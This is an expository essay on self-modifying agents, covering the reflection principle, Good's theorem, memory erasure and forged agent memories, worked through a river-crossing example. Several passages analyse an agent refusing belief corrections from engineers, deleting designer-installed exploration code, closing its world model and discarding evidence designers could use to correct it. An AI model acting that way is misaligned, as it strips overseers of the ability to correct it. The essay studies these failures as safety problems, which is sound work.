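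Van Fraassen (1995) came to a similar view of what violating the reflection principle means, in answering critics whose examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would disturb his judgment. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, van Fraassen concludes that a person who violates the principle cannot regard herself as following a rational policy for changing her opinions. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, likewise takes the original principle to be about learning or other favourable changes of belief. On this reading, Ulysses violates the principle because he correctly expects the sirens to disturb his judgment, so he has no need to change his current beliefs.

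The betting argument is also weaker than it looks. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), it works only if we assume that people are infallible in certain ways. Without those assumptions, a person can violate the reflection principle and still be safe from a guaranteed loss, as long as they update by Bayes' rule. Anyone who updates by another rule is still exposed to one. This fits the river example, where the mistake that loses the agent money is buying the ticket back later at 99 cents, not distrusting the 0.99 now.

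Huttegger's second argument for reflection uses accuracy instead of bets. A belief's inaccuracy is the squared distance between its probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it isn't. Judging by its current belief, the agent at the river expects an inaccuracy of $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$ if it keeps its belief at 0.6. It expects about 0.09 if it watches the lorry and about 0.39 if it makes the edit. So the agent expects learning to bring it closer to the truth and the edit to take it further away, even if it doesn't value accuracy for its own sake.

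### When a distorted belief is worth having

Real changes of belief often mix evidence with distortion. Briggs handles these cases by subtracting the expected error:

$$P\bigl(A \mid P_f(A) = r\bigr) = r - D_r,$$

where $D_r$ is the amount by which the agent expects a future belief of $r$ to exceed what its evidence will support. For the edit at the river, $D_r$ is $0.99 - 0.6 = 0.39$. The correction cancels the whole change, and the news that the edit is coming leaves the agent at 0.6.

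An example that Briggs takes from Patrick Maher falls in between. You are 90 per cent sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin has landed, but he is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he reports heads, the chance of heads is only 0.95, because he may be guessing. $D_r$ is therefore 0.05, and you should trust your future certainty almost entirely.

Someone like Persi could be useful at the river. Suppose a persuasive local knows the state of the bridge with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks an answer at random, and the agent will become almost certain of whatever he tells it. If he says the bridge is sound, the chance that it really is sound is about 0.97. The agent values the conversation at about 0.86 by its present beliefs, because it will usually cross when the bridge is sound and take the detour when it isn't. A realistic agent will therefore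 choose to listen, even though it knows the conversation will make it overconfident. It would have crossed at 0.97 anyway, so the extra confidence does no harm on this trip.

An agent can use the reflection principle to test whether a change is pure learning, and the realistic value function to test whether the change is worth making. Similarly, Huttegger counts forgetting as a kind of epistemic irrationality, though a person may still be right to accept a little of it when the alternative has serious drawbacks of other kinds.

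### Keeping a mistaken model

A realistic agent protects a false model as firmly as a true one. Suppose the bridge is sound and a team of engineers knows it. Raising the agent's belief to 0.99 would make it more accurate, and the agent would gain by crossing. But the agent judges the change by its current belief, which makes the change worth 0.6 and the detour worth 0.7. It will refuse the change, and it would give up anything less than 0.1 in value to stop the engineers from making it themselves.

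Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists the prediction model, along with the utility function and discounting, among the things that his optimal self-modifying agent will not change. The model can still improve through ordinary learning as the agent's history gets longer.

There is a limit to what a mistaken model can cost. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs. If $\epsilon$ bounds the error in the agent's beliefs, the most it can lose is

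$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)},$$

up to a constant factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, and so at most 10 to lose, the formula gives about 1.7 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and about 9.5 for $\epsilon = 0.1$, so an error that sounds modest can ruin nearly everything in the worst case. The loss doesn't grow with time, and it is no larger for an agent that can modify itself than for one that can't, because the agent makes no change that looks worse to it. But that gives no assurance that the loss will shrink. Tětek and colleagues also assume that no one outside the agent can correct it.

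Whether the agent resists correction depends on what it believes about the people offering it. If its model implies that the engineers have inspected the bridge and will write 0.99 if it is sound and 0.01 otherwise, the agent would value letting them edit its beliefs at 0.88 and would gladly let them. This is consistent with the earlier argument that an optimal agent gains nothing by editing its beliefs, because that argument covered edits that depend only on the agent's own history. The engineers' edit brings in the result of an inspection, as a percept would.

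If the agent models the engineers' edits and reports as unrelated to the bridge, it has no such reason to cooperate. To correct the agent, the engineers would have to change the part of its model that makes it ignore them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) counts preventing updates to the reward function as a form of tampering. An agent that blocks corrections to its world model creates much the same difficulty for its designers.

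*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that the pursuit of utility can push a self-modifying agent towards a compressed, closed world model, so that it treats observations that differ from its predictions as noise. Such an agent could still behave well in familiar tests, and the fault would appear only when it failed to update on new evidence.

A realistic agent with an open mind has a reason not to do this. If the agent at the river altered its model so that watching a lorry no longer gave it any information about bridges, it would expect to lose the 0.11 it gains from watching one. It might accept that loss if a simpler model saved enough computing time, and an ignorant agent might close its model without expecting any loss. The danger is also greater for an agent that starts with a closed model, because it believes no observation could improve its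 choices and so sees nothing to gain by opening its model.

### Losing the habit of exploring

A mistaken agent might still discover the truth by trying the bridge. Whether it tries depends on how much it would lose if the bridge failed. Suppose it makes the trip every day with $\gamma = 0.9$, and that one crossing would show whether the bridge is sound. Taking the detour every day is worth 7.

If a fall costs the agent only that day's trip, it should cross on the first day. There is a 0.6 probability that it can cross every day, for a total of 10, and a 0.4 probability that it falls, gets nothing that day and takes the detour from then on, for a total of 6.3. The average is 8.52. An agent that plans ahead this way needs no extra incentive to explore, because its calculation already includes the value of what it might learn.

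If a fall would destroy the agent, crossing is worth only $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, so the agent takes the detour every day and never finds out whether it was right. Designers can make an agent explore by having it occasionally act at random, or by Thompson sampling, in which it picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to have a reason to remove either method, and that reason can be strong, as the river example shows.

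Suppose the designers have given the agent at the river a 5 per cent chance of trying the bridge each day until it knows whether the bridge is sound. By its own beliefs, its future is worth about 6.66, and it can gain 0.34 by deleting the code that makes it explore. Under Thompson sampling, it would treat the bridge as sound on 60 per cent of days, which lowers the value to about 6.06 and gives it even more reason to delete the exploration code.

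The deletion is correct by the agent's own beliefs, and it may save the agent from destruction if the bridge is unsound. But if the bridge is sound, the agent gets 7, while the exploring version would have averaged about 8. After the deletion, the agent takes the detour every day, so its belief stays at 0.6 unless it gets evidence about the bridge in some other way.

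## Erasing or rewriting one's own memory

An agent can miss evidence by no longer exploring, and if it can edit its memory, it can also throw away evidence it already has. Suppose the agent at the river can inspect the bridge before choosing a route, and the inspection is free and always accurate. Before setting out, the agent could erase the result or replace it with one it likes better.

### What an edit leaves the agent able to do

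One can describe a memory edit as a function $f$ that maps the true history $h$ to a stored record $f(h)$. The agent adds later percepts to this record as usual. It now applies its policy to the record instead of the history, choosing the action $\pi(f(h))$. If $f$ maps two different histories to the same record, the agent has to act the same way after both.

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies, and let $\Pi_f$ be the set of policies that depend on the history only through $f(h)$. The edited agent can follow only the policies in $\Pi_f$. These all belong to $\Pi$ too, and the best member of a subset cannot be better than the best member of the whole set, so

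$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_f} V^{\pi} \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V^{\pi}.$$

Here $V^{\pi}$ is the value of $\pi$ before the inspection, when the agent still considers both results possible. The inequality holds even if the agent can also choose which policy will read the edited record. As before, this assumes that the edit affects the world only through the agent's later actions.

At the river there are two possible results and two routes, which makes four plans.

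| Plan | Value before the inspection | Available after erasing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross if sound, detour if unsound | $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.88$ | No |
| Always take the detour | $0.7$ | Yes |
| Always cross | $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$ | Yes |
| Detour if sound, cross if unsound | $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.42$ | No |

The inspection raises the value of the trip from 0.7 to 0.88. If the agent erases the result before acting, the value returns to 0.7.

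A plan to record "sound" whatever the inspection shows is even worse than erasing the result. It leaves the same two plans available as erasing does, because the entry is the same in every case. But the later agent mistakes the entry for a real result and always crosses, which is worth 0.6. If it remembered the plan, it would ignore the entry and take the detour.

These values are averages over the two results, but a real agent might decide whether to edit its memory after seeing the result. If the bridge is sound, the agent loses 0.3 by erasing the result, because it takes the detour when it could have crossed. If the bridge is unsound, it loses nothing on this trip by erasing the result, since it takes the detour either way. It loses 0.7 if it changes "unsound" to "sound".

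Even erasing bad news can do harm if more evidence might follow. An agent that has forgotten the bridge is unsound goes back to a probability of 0.6, so it would like to wait and see whether the heavy lorry gets across. An unsound bridge carries the lorry safely a quarter of the time, and if that happened the agent would cross and fall in. The agent should therefore expect to lose $0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.175$, by the beliefs it had before erasing the result.

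### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in Hosiasson's 1931 paper. Ramsey had also proved the result before Good, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published decades after his death.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the agent has to choose one of the acts $A_1, \ldots, A_n$, and that an observation will have exactly one of the results $E_k$. Let $U(A_j \mid E_k)$ be the expected utility of $A_j$ given $E_k$. An agent that chooses without looking has to pick one act for every result, while an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each. The two values are

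$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Choosing now:}\quad & \max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,U(A_j \mid E_k)\\
\text{Looking first:}\quad & \sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j U(A_j \mid E_k)
\end{aligned}
$$

Let $A^*$ be the best act for an agent that chooses now. After any result $E_k$, the best act is at least as good as $A^*$, because $A^*$ is still one of the options. Averaging over the results, weighted by $P(E_k)$, shows that looking at the evidence first is worth at least as much as choosing now. It is worth more exactly when some possible result would make another act better than $A^*$.

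The preamble to Ramsey's note describes collecting evidence as gambling with one's expectation. At the river, an agent that gives the bridge a probability $p$ of being sound has an expected payoff of $p$ or 0.7, whichever is larger. If $p$ is 0.6, inspecting the bridge replaces a certain 0.7 with a 0.6 chance of 1 and a 0.4 chance of 0.7. The agent can't lose this gamble, because the detour stays open whatever it finds, but it gives up any gain if it erases the result.

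The theorem requires evidence to be "free" in a strict sense. According to Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, neither making the observation nor getting a particular result may change the utility of any outcome. For memory edits, this condition plays much the same role as modification-independence. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that finds some knowledge painful or that deals with people who respond to what it knows. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false as it stands and examines what the proof presupposes.

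*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's argument to agents that update on uncertain information. This would cover a faded entry that makes one result more likely but not certain.

### Records that lose information gradually

Memories can also become unreliable without disappearing. Ye compares such cases using an idea from the statistician David Blackwell. One source of evidence is a "garbling" of another if someone could reproduce it by adding noise to the other's results, where the noise is unrelated to the state of the world. In Ye's example, a teacher writes down the date of an exam and Ben, who has poor eyesight, copies it. No one can learn more about the exam from Ben's copy than from the teacher's note.

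An edit that depends only on the existing record is a garbling of that record, even if the edit is random. Suppose a fault in the agent's memory changes "unsound" to "sound" a quarter of the time. The record then gives the same information about the bridge as watching the lorry does, and the trip is worth 0.81, compared with 0.88 with an intact record and 0.7 with a blank one.

Ye explains the loss by looking at which actions the agent can match to which states of the world. With a weather forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time, a person can arrange to carry an umbrella on 90 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones. She can also behave exactly like someone with an 80 per cent reliable forecast by following her own forecast with probability 7/8 and doing the opposite otherwise. Someone with the worse forecast can't imitate her. Following Blackwell, Ye proves that a more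 informative source always allows every such plan that a less informative one does, and in some decisions it allows more.

Blackwell's work also implies that an edit that loses information about the world would lower the value of some possible decision. Whether the edit harms a particular agent depends on whether the agent will ever face such a decision.

### Forgetting that does no harm

An agent can safely forget anything that has no bearing on its later choices. Statisticians call a summary that preserves everything relevant in a set of data a sufficient statistic. Here, a summary $T(h)$ of the agent's full history $h$ is sufficient if it gives the same probabilities for later percepts as $h$ does, whatever actions the agent takes. The summary must also preserve anything about the past that the utility function depends on. An agent whose goal is to visit every town once has to remember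 which towns it has visited, even if this does not help it predict anything.

Suppose the agent has recorded for 100 days whether a ferry was late, and believes that each day has the same unknown chance of a delay, independently of the others. Only the number of late days then matters for predicting future delays. If the ferry was late on 20 days, and the agent began by treating every possible chance as equally likely, its probability of a delay tomorrow is $21/102$, or about 0.21, whatever order the late days came in. The full list takes 100 bits to store and the count takes 7, plus a few more if the agent also has to store the number of days. The agent can therefore modify its memory by replacing the list with the count, without changing its predictions about the ferry.

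The summary is sufficient only according to the agent's world model. If the ferry is late on Mondays and punctual otherwise, the list would show the pattern but the count would not. An agent that gave this possibility any weight would have a reason to keep the list, while one that ruled it out would expect to lose nothing by deleting it. Deleting the list would destroy evidence that the designers could have used to correct the agent.

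For a single decision, the agent can store even less. After inspecting the bridge, it could write down "cross" or "detour" and forget why. This is safe if nothing else can happen before it chooses, but if more evidence might arrive, the agent may need to know how strong its original reasons were.

An edit can also change every entry without losing any information. Suppose the agent always inspects the bridge and deletes the result only when it is bad. If its later self knows this habit, it can infer from a blank record that the bridge is unsound. The function $f$ still gives the two histories different records, so all four plans remain available. To spare itself the bad news, the agent would have to forget the habit too.

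### Forgetting that saves something

Good's theorem does not apply when storing or reading evidence uses up the agent's resources. In that case, the agent may be right to delete useful evidence.

Suppose the agent has to search its whole record to find the result of the inspection, and that reading each entry takes time worth 0.001. The record also contains 200 entries about the weather on past journeys, which will never affect another decision. Searching all 201 entries takes time worth about 0.2, but the inspection result is worth only 0.18, so the agent would do better to ignore its memory and take the detour. If it can first delete the weather entries without spending any time, the search takes time worth only 0.001 and the trip is worth 0.879. Deleting them would still be worthwhile if they had some later use worth less than 0.179.

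The burden of storing information matters most when the agent can easily get the information again. If keeping the inspection result until the trip lowers the agent's payoff by 0.03 and repeating the inspection lowers it by 0.02, the agent should forget the result and inspect again, which gives it 0.86 instead of 0.85.

An agent with a finite memory may have to choose what to forget. Suppose it has room for one result and will make two trips, the second by ferry or by road. The ferry has a 0.9 probability of running and is worth 1 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't, while the road is worth 0.7. Without a report on whether the ferry is running, the agent would take the ferry, for an expected value of 0.9. With the report, it would take the road when the ferry isn't running, for an expected value of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.97$. The report is therefore worth 0.07. The bridge inspection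 for the first trip is worth 0.18, so the agent should overwrite the ferry report with the inspection result. The inspection result is worth more because the agent is more likely to change its route after seeing it.

The agent might keep both by painting a mark on the bridge, provided nobody paints over it. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study this use of the environment in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, where they define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. For example, a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark her place can tell from the fold that she has already seen the page unfolded. They prove that if a history of two or more observations includes an artifact, the history can be shortened by at least one observation without losing information about the next observation. An agent that plans further ahead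 would also need the shortened history to keep the information about later observations.

Martin and colleagues also tested the idea with simulated agents that had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. In one comparison, an agent with 16 adjustable weights per action could see the shortest path marked on the grid. It earned more total reward than an agent of the same design with 64 weights per action and no visible path. Some other paths gave no such advantage. They measured memory by the number of weights an agent can learn, so the result is only indirect evidence about how much of its history an agent needs to store.

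### Agents that refuse free evidence

Good's proof assumes that the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory that allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. In her theory, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well:

$$u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\bigl(P(\text{at least } u_i)\bigr)\,(u_i - u_{i-1}),$$

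where $u_1 < u_2 < \cdots < u_n$ are the utilities of the possible outcomes. If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, the agent is averse to risk, because a 0.6 chance of an improvement counts as only 0.36 of it.

Suppose the agent at the river values its options this way, with $r(p) = p^2$. Taking the detour is still worth 0.7, since nothing about it is uncertain. If the agent watches the lorry and sees it cross safely, its probability that the bridge is sound rises to about 0.86. Crossing is then worth $0.86^2$, or about 0.73, so the agent crosses. Before it watches, however, it can see that this plan gives it a 0.6 chance of getting 1, a 0.3 chance of getting 0.7 and a 0.1 chance of falling in. By its own standard, the plan is worth

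$$0.9^2 \times 0.7 + 0.6^2 \times 0.3 = 0.675.$$

This is less than 0.7, so the agent prefers not to watch, even for free, because an unsound bridge has a 0.1 chance of carrying the lorry and misleading the agent. It would still welcome the perfect inspection, which can't mislead it and is worth about 0.81 by the same formula. Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that it can be irrational to look for more evidence when the gains from good evidence don't outweigh the risk of misleading evidence.

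Ye reports Peter Wakker's view that such theories conflict with Good's theorem because they reject the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent's preference between two options cannot depend on what it would get in cases where both give the same result. The risk-averse agent prefers always taking the detour to crossing if the lorry gets over safely and taking the detour otherwise. The two plans differ only when the lorry gets over safely, yet in that case the agent would rather cross.

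Agents with imprecise probabilities, who use a range of probabilities when they have no good reason to settle on one, can also refuse evidence. This happens, for example, if they judge each option by its lowest expected utility over the range. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discussed the problem in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008).

Suppose the agent thinks a second bridge downstream has a 0.8 probability of being sound. Crossing is worth 0.8, so it plans to cross rather than take the detour. A stranger who knows whether the bridge is sound offers to tell the agent. The agent has no idea whether he is honest, and puts the probability that he will tell the truth anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If he calls the bridge sound, the agent's probability that it is sound spreads to a range from about 0.31 to 0.97. If he calls it unsound, the range is the same, because he might be lying.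 Either way, the lowest expected utility of crossing falls to 0.31 and the agent takes the detour. Since the agent can foresee this, it would give up any amount of utility less than 0.1 to avoid hearing his answer.

Defenders of expected utility regard such refusals as evidence against the theories that recommend them. Ye notes that Briggs and Wakker both consider the refusals a serious problem. In the stranger's case, for example, the imprecise agent refuses to listen even though every probability in its range would support listening. An agent that maximised expected utility would value listening at 0.8 or more for any single probability that the stranger is telling the truth, and at about 0.90 if that probability were 0.9. Another reply is that evidence of this kind is not really free, because learning it has a downside that the description of the case omits.

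In *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence*, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow argue that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, then avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs. They leave open whether to accept this conclusion or reject that kind of risk-avoidance. Some rules for imprecise probabilities reduce the conflict because they allow an agent to refuse free evidence but don't require it to.

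Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can do worse by looking at evidence if it can't tell exactly what evidence it has. Ye discusses an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4. A glance rules out only the direction opposite the true one. If the hand points to 1, the agent still considers 4, 1 and 2 possible, so it thinks the number is even with probability 2/3. It will accept a bet that wins 40 cents if the number is even and loses 60 cents if it is odd. If the hand points to an even number, the agent will accept the opposite bet, so when both bets are available it always loses 60 cents. Without the glance, it would have declined both.

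This agent would gain by erasing what it saw because it fails to notice that it is left with 4, 1 and 2 only when the hand points to 1. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent knows exactly which percepts it has received, so the problem cannot arise while its memory is intact. It could arise for an agent that misreads its own record.

In all these cases, extra evidence still gives the agent more plans to choose from, but the agent expects that its later self will not follow the plan that looks best now. This problem does not arise for an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that can identify its evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, because the plan that is best in advance also recommends the best act after each result. Ye therefore proposes the more limited principle that more informative evidence is always preferable for an agent that is certain to follow the plan it judged best beforehand.

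Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would stick to such a plan. Some hold that it should, since otherwise it undermines its own best plan. Others object that sticking to the plan sometimes means choosing an act the agent no longer prefers. For example, the risk-averse agent would have to take the detour after seeing the lorry cross, though by then it would rather use the bridge. According to Ye, most philosophers working on the value of evidence side with the second group.

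Before watching the lorry, an agent that can modify itself could install the rule "take the detour whatever happens to the lorry". Watching would then neither harm nor help it. An automatic eraser that deleted the observation before the agent chose a route would have the same effect. Either change would be worth 0.025 to a risk-averse agent that could not avoid seeing the lorry, so such an agent can have a reason to modify itself that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser in the same position would lack.

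## When something else can alter the agent's memory

The agent at the river will not change "unsound" to "sound" in its own record, because it foresees that it would then cross and fall in. But someone else who can write to its memory could make the same change without its consent, and so alter its behavior without altering its goal. The agent would then reason correctly from a false record. The theorems about self-modification would no longer apply, because they assume that every policy receives the true history. The agent might also agree to changes it would otherwise refuse. If its record says that the bridge is sound, it sees no harm on this trip in installing the rule "cross every bridge".

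Suppose the agent always inspects the bridge accurately, but with probability $c$ a vandal then sets the entry to "sound", whatever the inspection showed. With $c = 0.25$, this lowers the value of the trip from 0.88 to 0.81, just as a random fault in the memory would, so an agent that trusts its record would give up anything less than 0.07 to lock its memory. If it can't do that, knowing about the vandal helps it surprisingly little. After reading "sound", it should give the bridge a probability of $0.6/(0.6 + 0.4c)$ of being sound, which stays above 0.7 until $c$ reaches about 0.64. For smaller $c$, it should cross anyway, unless it can tell a forged entry from a genuine one.

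### Would I have acted this way?

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, asked whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could detect such forgeries. In their model, the environment's output at each step becomes the agent's entire memory. The output may be the true history with the latest action and percept added, or something else. The agent plans as if its memory were the true history. The environment cannot change the agent's code.

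Their Theorem 1 states that some records are provably false. A deterministic agent, one that always acts the same way given the same memory, can run its policy on the recorded percepts and compare the results with the recorded actions. If it finds an action it would not have taken, the record is false. Suppose the river agent's record shows that it reached the bridge with no evidence about the bridge and walked across. Its policy is to take the detour when the probability is 0.6, so this cannot have happened.

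A more careful forger would first add an entry in which the lorry crosses safely. The agent would then have crossed at 0.86, so the record would pass the check. The check can detect false percepts only if they would have led the agent to act differently from what the record shows.

It might seem that nobody could forge a long record of complicated behaviour, since the forger would have to predict every action. Theorem 2 shows how to avoid this by letting the agent supply the actions itself:

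1. The environment interacts with the agent normally for, say, ten steps.
2. It deletes the last five of these steps from the record and changes the last percept that remains.
3. It goes back to the beginning and repeats the process.

Every action in the record is genuine, because the agent chose it in response to the percepts recorded before it. The altered percept comes at the end of the record, and the agent has not yet responded to it. After 1,000 steps, the environment has altered the record 100 times and the agent remembers only about 500 steps, but its record has passed the check throughout.

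An environment that can alter the agent's memory can also learn more about the agent than the agent realises. For example, an interrogator could ask a question, note the answer, erase the agent's memory of the exchange and try a different question.

An agent with a reliable clock would detect the trick, since a record of 500 steps is too short after 1,000 actions. Orseau and Ring therefore also consider forgeries of the right length. To make one, the environment has to predict the agent's behavior, because the record must include actions that the agent did not take but would have taken.

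### Forging a record of the right length

Whether the environment can do this depends on what the agent wants. Orseau and Ring compare three kinds of agent, but here they offer arguments instead of proofs, which would need additional formal tools.

A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever the next percept is the one it considered most likely, and 0 otherwise. In a deterministic environment that a program can simulate, it makes fewer mistakes than there are bits in the shortest such program. After its last mistake it predicts perfectly, and its behaviour becomes computable. A forger can use two such environments, one where every percept is 0 and one where every percept is 1. It can wait until the agent's behaviour would be computable in both, work out the record the agent would have in each, and then switch the agent's memory from one record to the other at every step. The agent's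 whole recorded past keeps changing, yet each record has the right length and contains only actions the agent would have taken.

A similar argument applies to a reward-seeking agent such as AIXI. In some environments it eventually stops exploring and settles into computable behaviour, which a forger can imitate. A designer could make it explore more, but to earn high rewards it must still spend a growing share of its time exploiting what it knows. If the forger can predict when the agent will do this, the deception still works.

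A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out false hypotheses about its environment as quickly as possible. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau told Muehlhauser that this goal is appealing because an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its surroundings but can't fake new knowledge, since it already knows whatever it would put there. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can alter this agent's record only finitely many times if the record must keep passing the check and matching the clock.

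The argument is by contradiction. If a forger could always predict the agent's next action, there could be two environments that respond identically to the predicted actions but differently to some other action. The agent would never try that other action, so it would never find out which environment it was in. But Orseau had proved that this kind of agent does eventually find out. The forger therefore cannot always predict the agent's actions, and so cannot keep inventing a past that passes the check.

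Orseau and Ring acknowledge a gap in this argument. A forger might be able to turn a genuine record into a different one that also passes, without predicting anything. Swapping every 0 and 1 would not work, because the agent's first action is always the same, but they do not rule out subtler transformations. The argument also relies on a convergence proof that covers only deterministic environments. Orseau told Muehlhauser that in a noisy world the agent might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. He was then finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Hutter on a version of the agent without this defect.

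Even if the argument is right, a finite number of forgeries may do serious harm. A single false entry about the bridge could lead the river agent into the water. The protection also depends on the agent wanting knowledge above everything else, so it does not apply to an agent whose goal is to win at chess or reach a town.

The check works only if the agent's code is intact. If something had rewritten the code, the agent would compare its past actions with what its present code would do, and an accurate record might fail the check. Orseau and Ring leave this problem open. They also don't say how an agent that acts at random could check its record, which matters because they show that such an agent sometimes does much better.

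### When random choice beats every fixed rule

Theorem 3 describes an environment that exploits predictable agents. At each of the first two steps, it gives no reward and sets the agent's memory to $o_0$. It also records the agent's second action, $a_2$. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does anything other than $a_2$. If the agent repeats $a_2$, the environment gives no reward and sets the memory to $o_0$ again.

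A deterministic agent finds $o_0$ in its memory at the third step, as it did at the second, so it repeats $a_2$. It gets nothing, finds $o_0$ again and remains stuck forever. It can't count its attempts or notice that it is failing, because its memory never changes. An agent that picks uniformly at random from its set of actions $A$ repeats $a_2$ only with probability $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Its average reward is therefore

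$$1 - \frac{1}{|A|}.$$

Orseau and Ring's proof gives the random agent's average reward as $1/|A|$, which appears to be a slip. That is the probability of repeating $a_2$ and getting nothing, so the average should be $1 - 1/|A|$. The two figures agree only if there are two actions. With ten actions, the random agent averages 0.9, not 0.1. The theorem still holds, and the correction strengthens it, because the random agent's advantage approaches the maximum of 1 as the number of actions grows.

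The agent needs to act at random only some of the time. If it has at least three actions, it can toss a coin to choose between two of them whenever it finds $o_0$, and always take the third after a reward. Sooner or later it chooses an action other than $a_2$ by coin toss, and from then on it earns a reward at every step.

AIXI does not need randomness because nothing can overwrite its record. Orseau and Ring compare their result with game theory, where a player may have to randomise to avoid being predictable. The theorem shows only that some environments reward randomness, not that an agent with a bad memory should usually act at random.

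Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, had found a similar effect in a problem with nothing hostile in it. A driver in a bar is planning his journey home. The second exit from the highway leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he misses both he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

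A fixed rule must tell him to do the same thing at both exits. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. But if he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he can expect

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. He has to make a fresh random choice at each exit, because tossing a coin once in the bar would only select one of the two fixed rules, and the average could not exceed 1.

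Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may face two decisions on one path that it can't tell apart, a condition they call absentmindedness. Ordinary forgetting isn't enough, so a river agent that has lost its inspection result and has one choice to make can do no better than take the detour. In Theorem 3, the environment creates absentmindedness by repeatedly restoring the same memory.

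### Changing the plan at the exit

Suppose the driver planned in the bar to continue at every exit. He will pass both exits, so when he reaches one, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2$, which is more than the motel is worth. Yet he has learned nothing since he left the bar, because he already knew there that he would reach an exit.

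The better plan, to continue with probability 2/3, has the same problem. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so the probability that he is at the first is $1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6$. If he now chooses a new probability $p$ of continuing at this exit and any later one, the best value is 1/3. The only value he would not want to revise is $p = 4/9$, which was worth only 32/27, or about 1.19, when he was in the bar.

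Piccione and Rubinstein show that the conflict disappears if he treats his choice at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he will continue there with probability 2/3 whatever he does now. Exiting is worth $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. If he continues, he gets an average of 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, so continuing is also worth $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$. He therefore has no reason to abandon his plan. They prove the same for every optimal plan, though they do not claim that this is always the right way to reason at the exit.

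*The Absent-Minded Driver*, a reply to Piccione and Rubinstein's paper, maintains that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but do not conflict. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues instead for describing the problem so that decisions on the same path always count as separate. Piccione and Rubinstein took no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, but they thought it obvious that the driver should stick to the best plan he could make in the bar.

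An agent that expects to reconsider at each exit, and to end up continuing with probability 4/9, has a reason to modify itself before it sets out. If it installed a rule to continue with probability 2/3 and never reconsider, its expected payoff would rise from $32/27$ to $4/3$, a gain of about 0.15, because its later self could not revise a good plan.

An absentminded agent can also assign probabilities in more than one way. Suppose a fair coin sends it down a short road with one checkpoint or a long road with two identical ones. When it reaches a checkpoint, it could count each possible visit equally and give the short road a probability of 1/3. Or it could keep the short road at 1/2 and divide the other half between the long road's two checkpoints. Piccione and Rubinstein consider both methods reasonable, but the second exposes the agent to bad bets. An agent using it would accept a bet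 that pays \$1.10 on the short road and loses \$1 on the long one. If it gets the same offer at every checkpoint, it wins \$1.10 half the time and loses \$2 the other half, an average loss of 45 cents.

### Guessing the past from the present memory

The driver knows the road, but Orseau and Ring also consider an agent that does not know what world it is in or how many steps it has taken. This agent knows its memory may be false, and it has to work out from its present memory $m$ alone which environments are likely to have produced that memory.

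They begin with an agent that only observes. For a deterministic environment $q$, let $w_q$ be its prior weight, which is higher for simpler environments. Let $\gamma_t$ be the weight given to step $t$, and let $\Gamma$ be the sum of these weights. The probability of finding $m$ in memory at some unknown time is then

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,q \text{ outputs } m \text{ at } t} \gamma_t.$$

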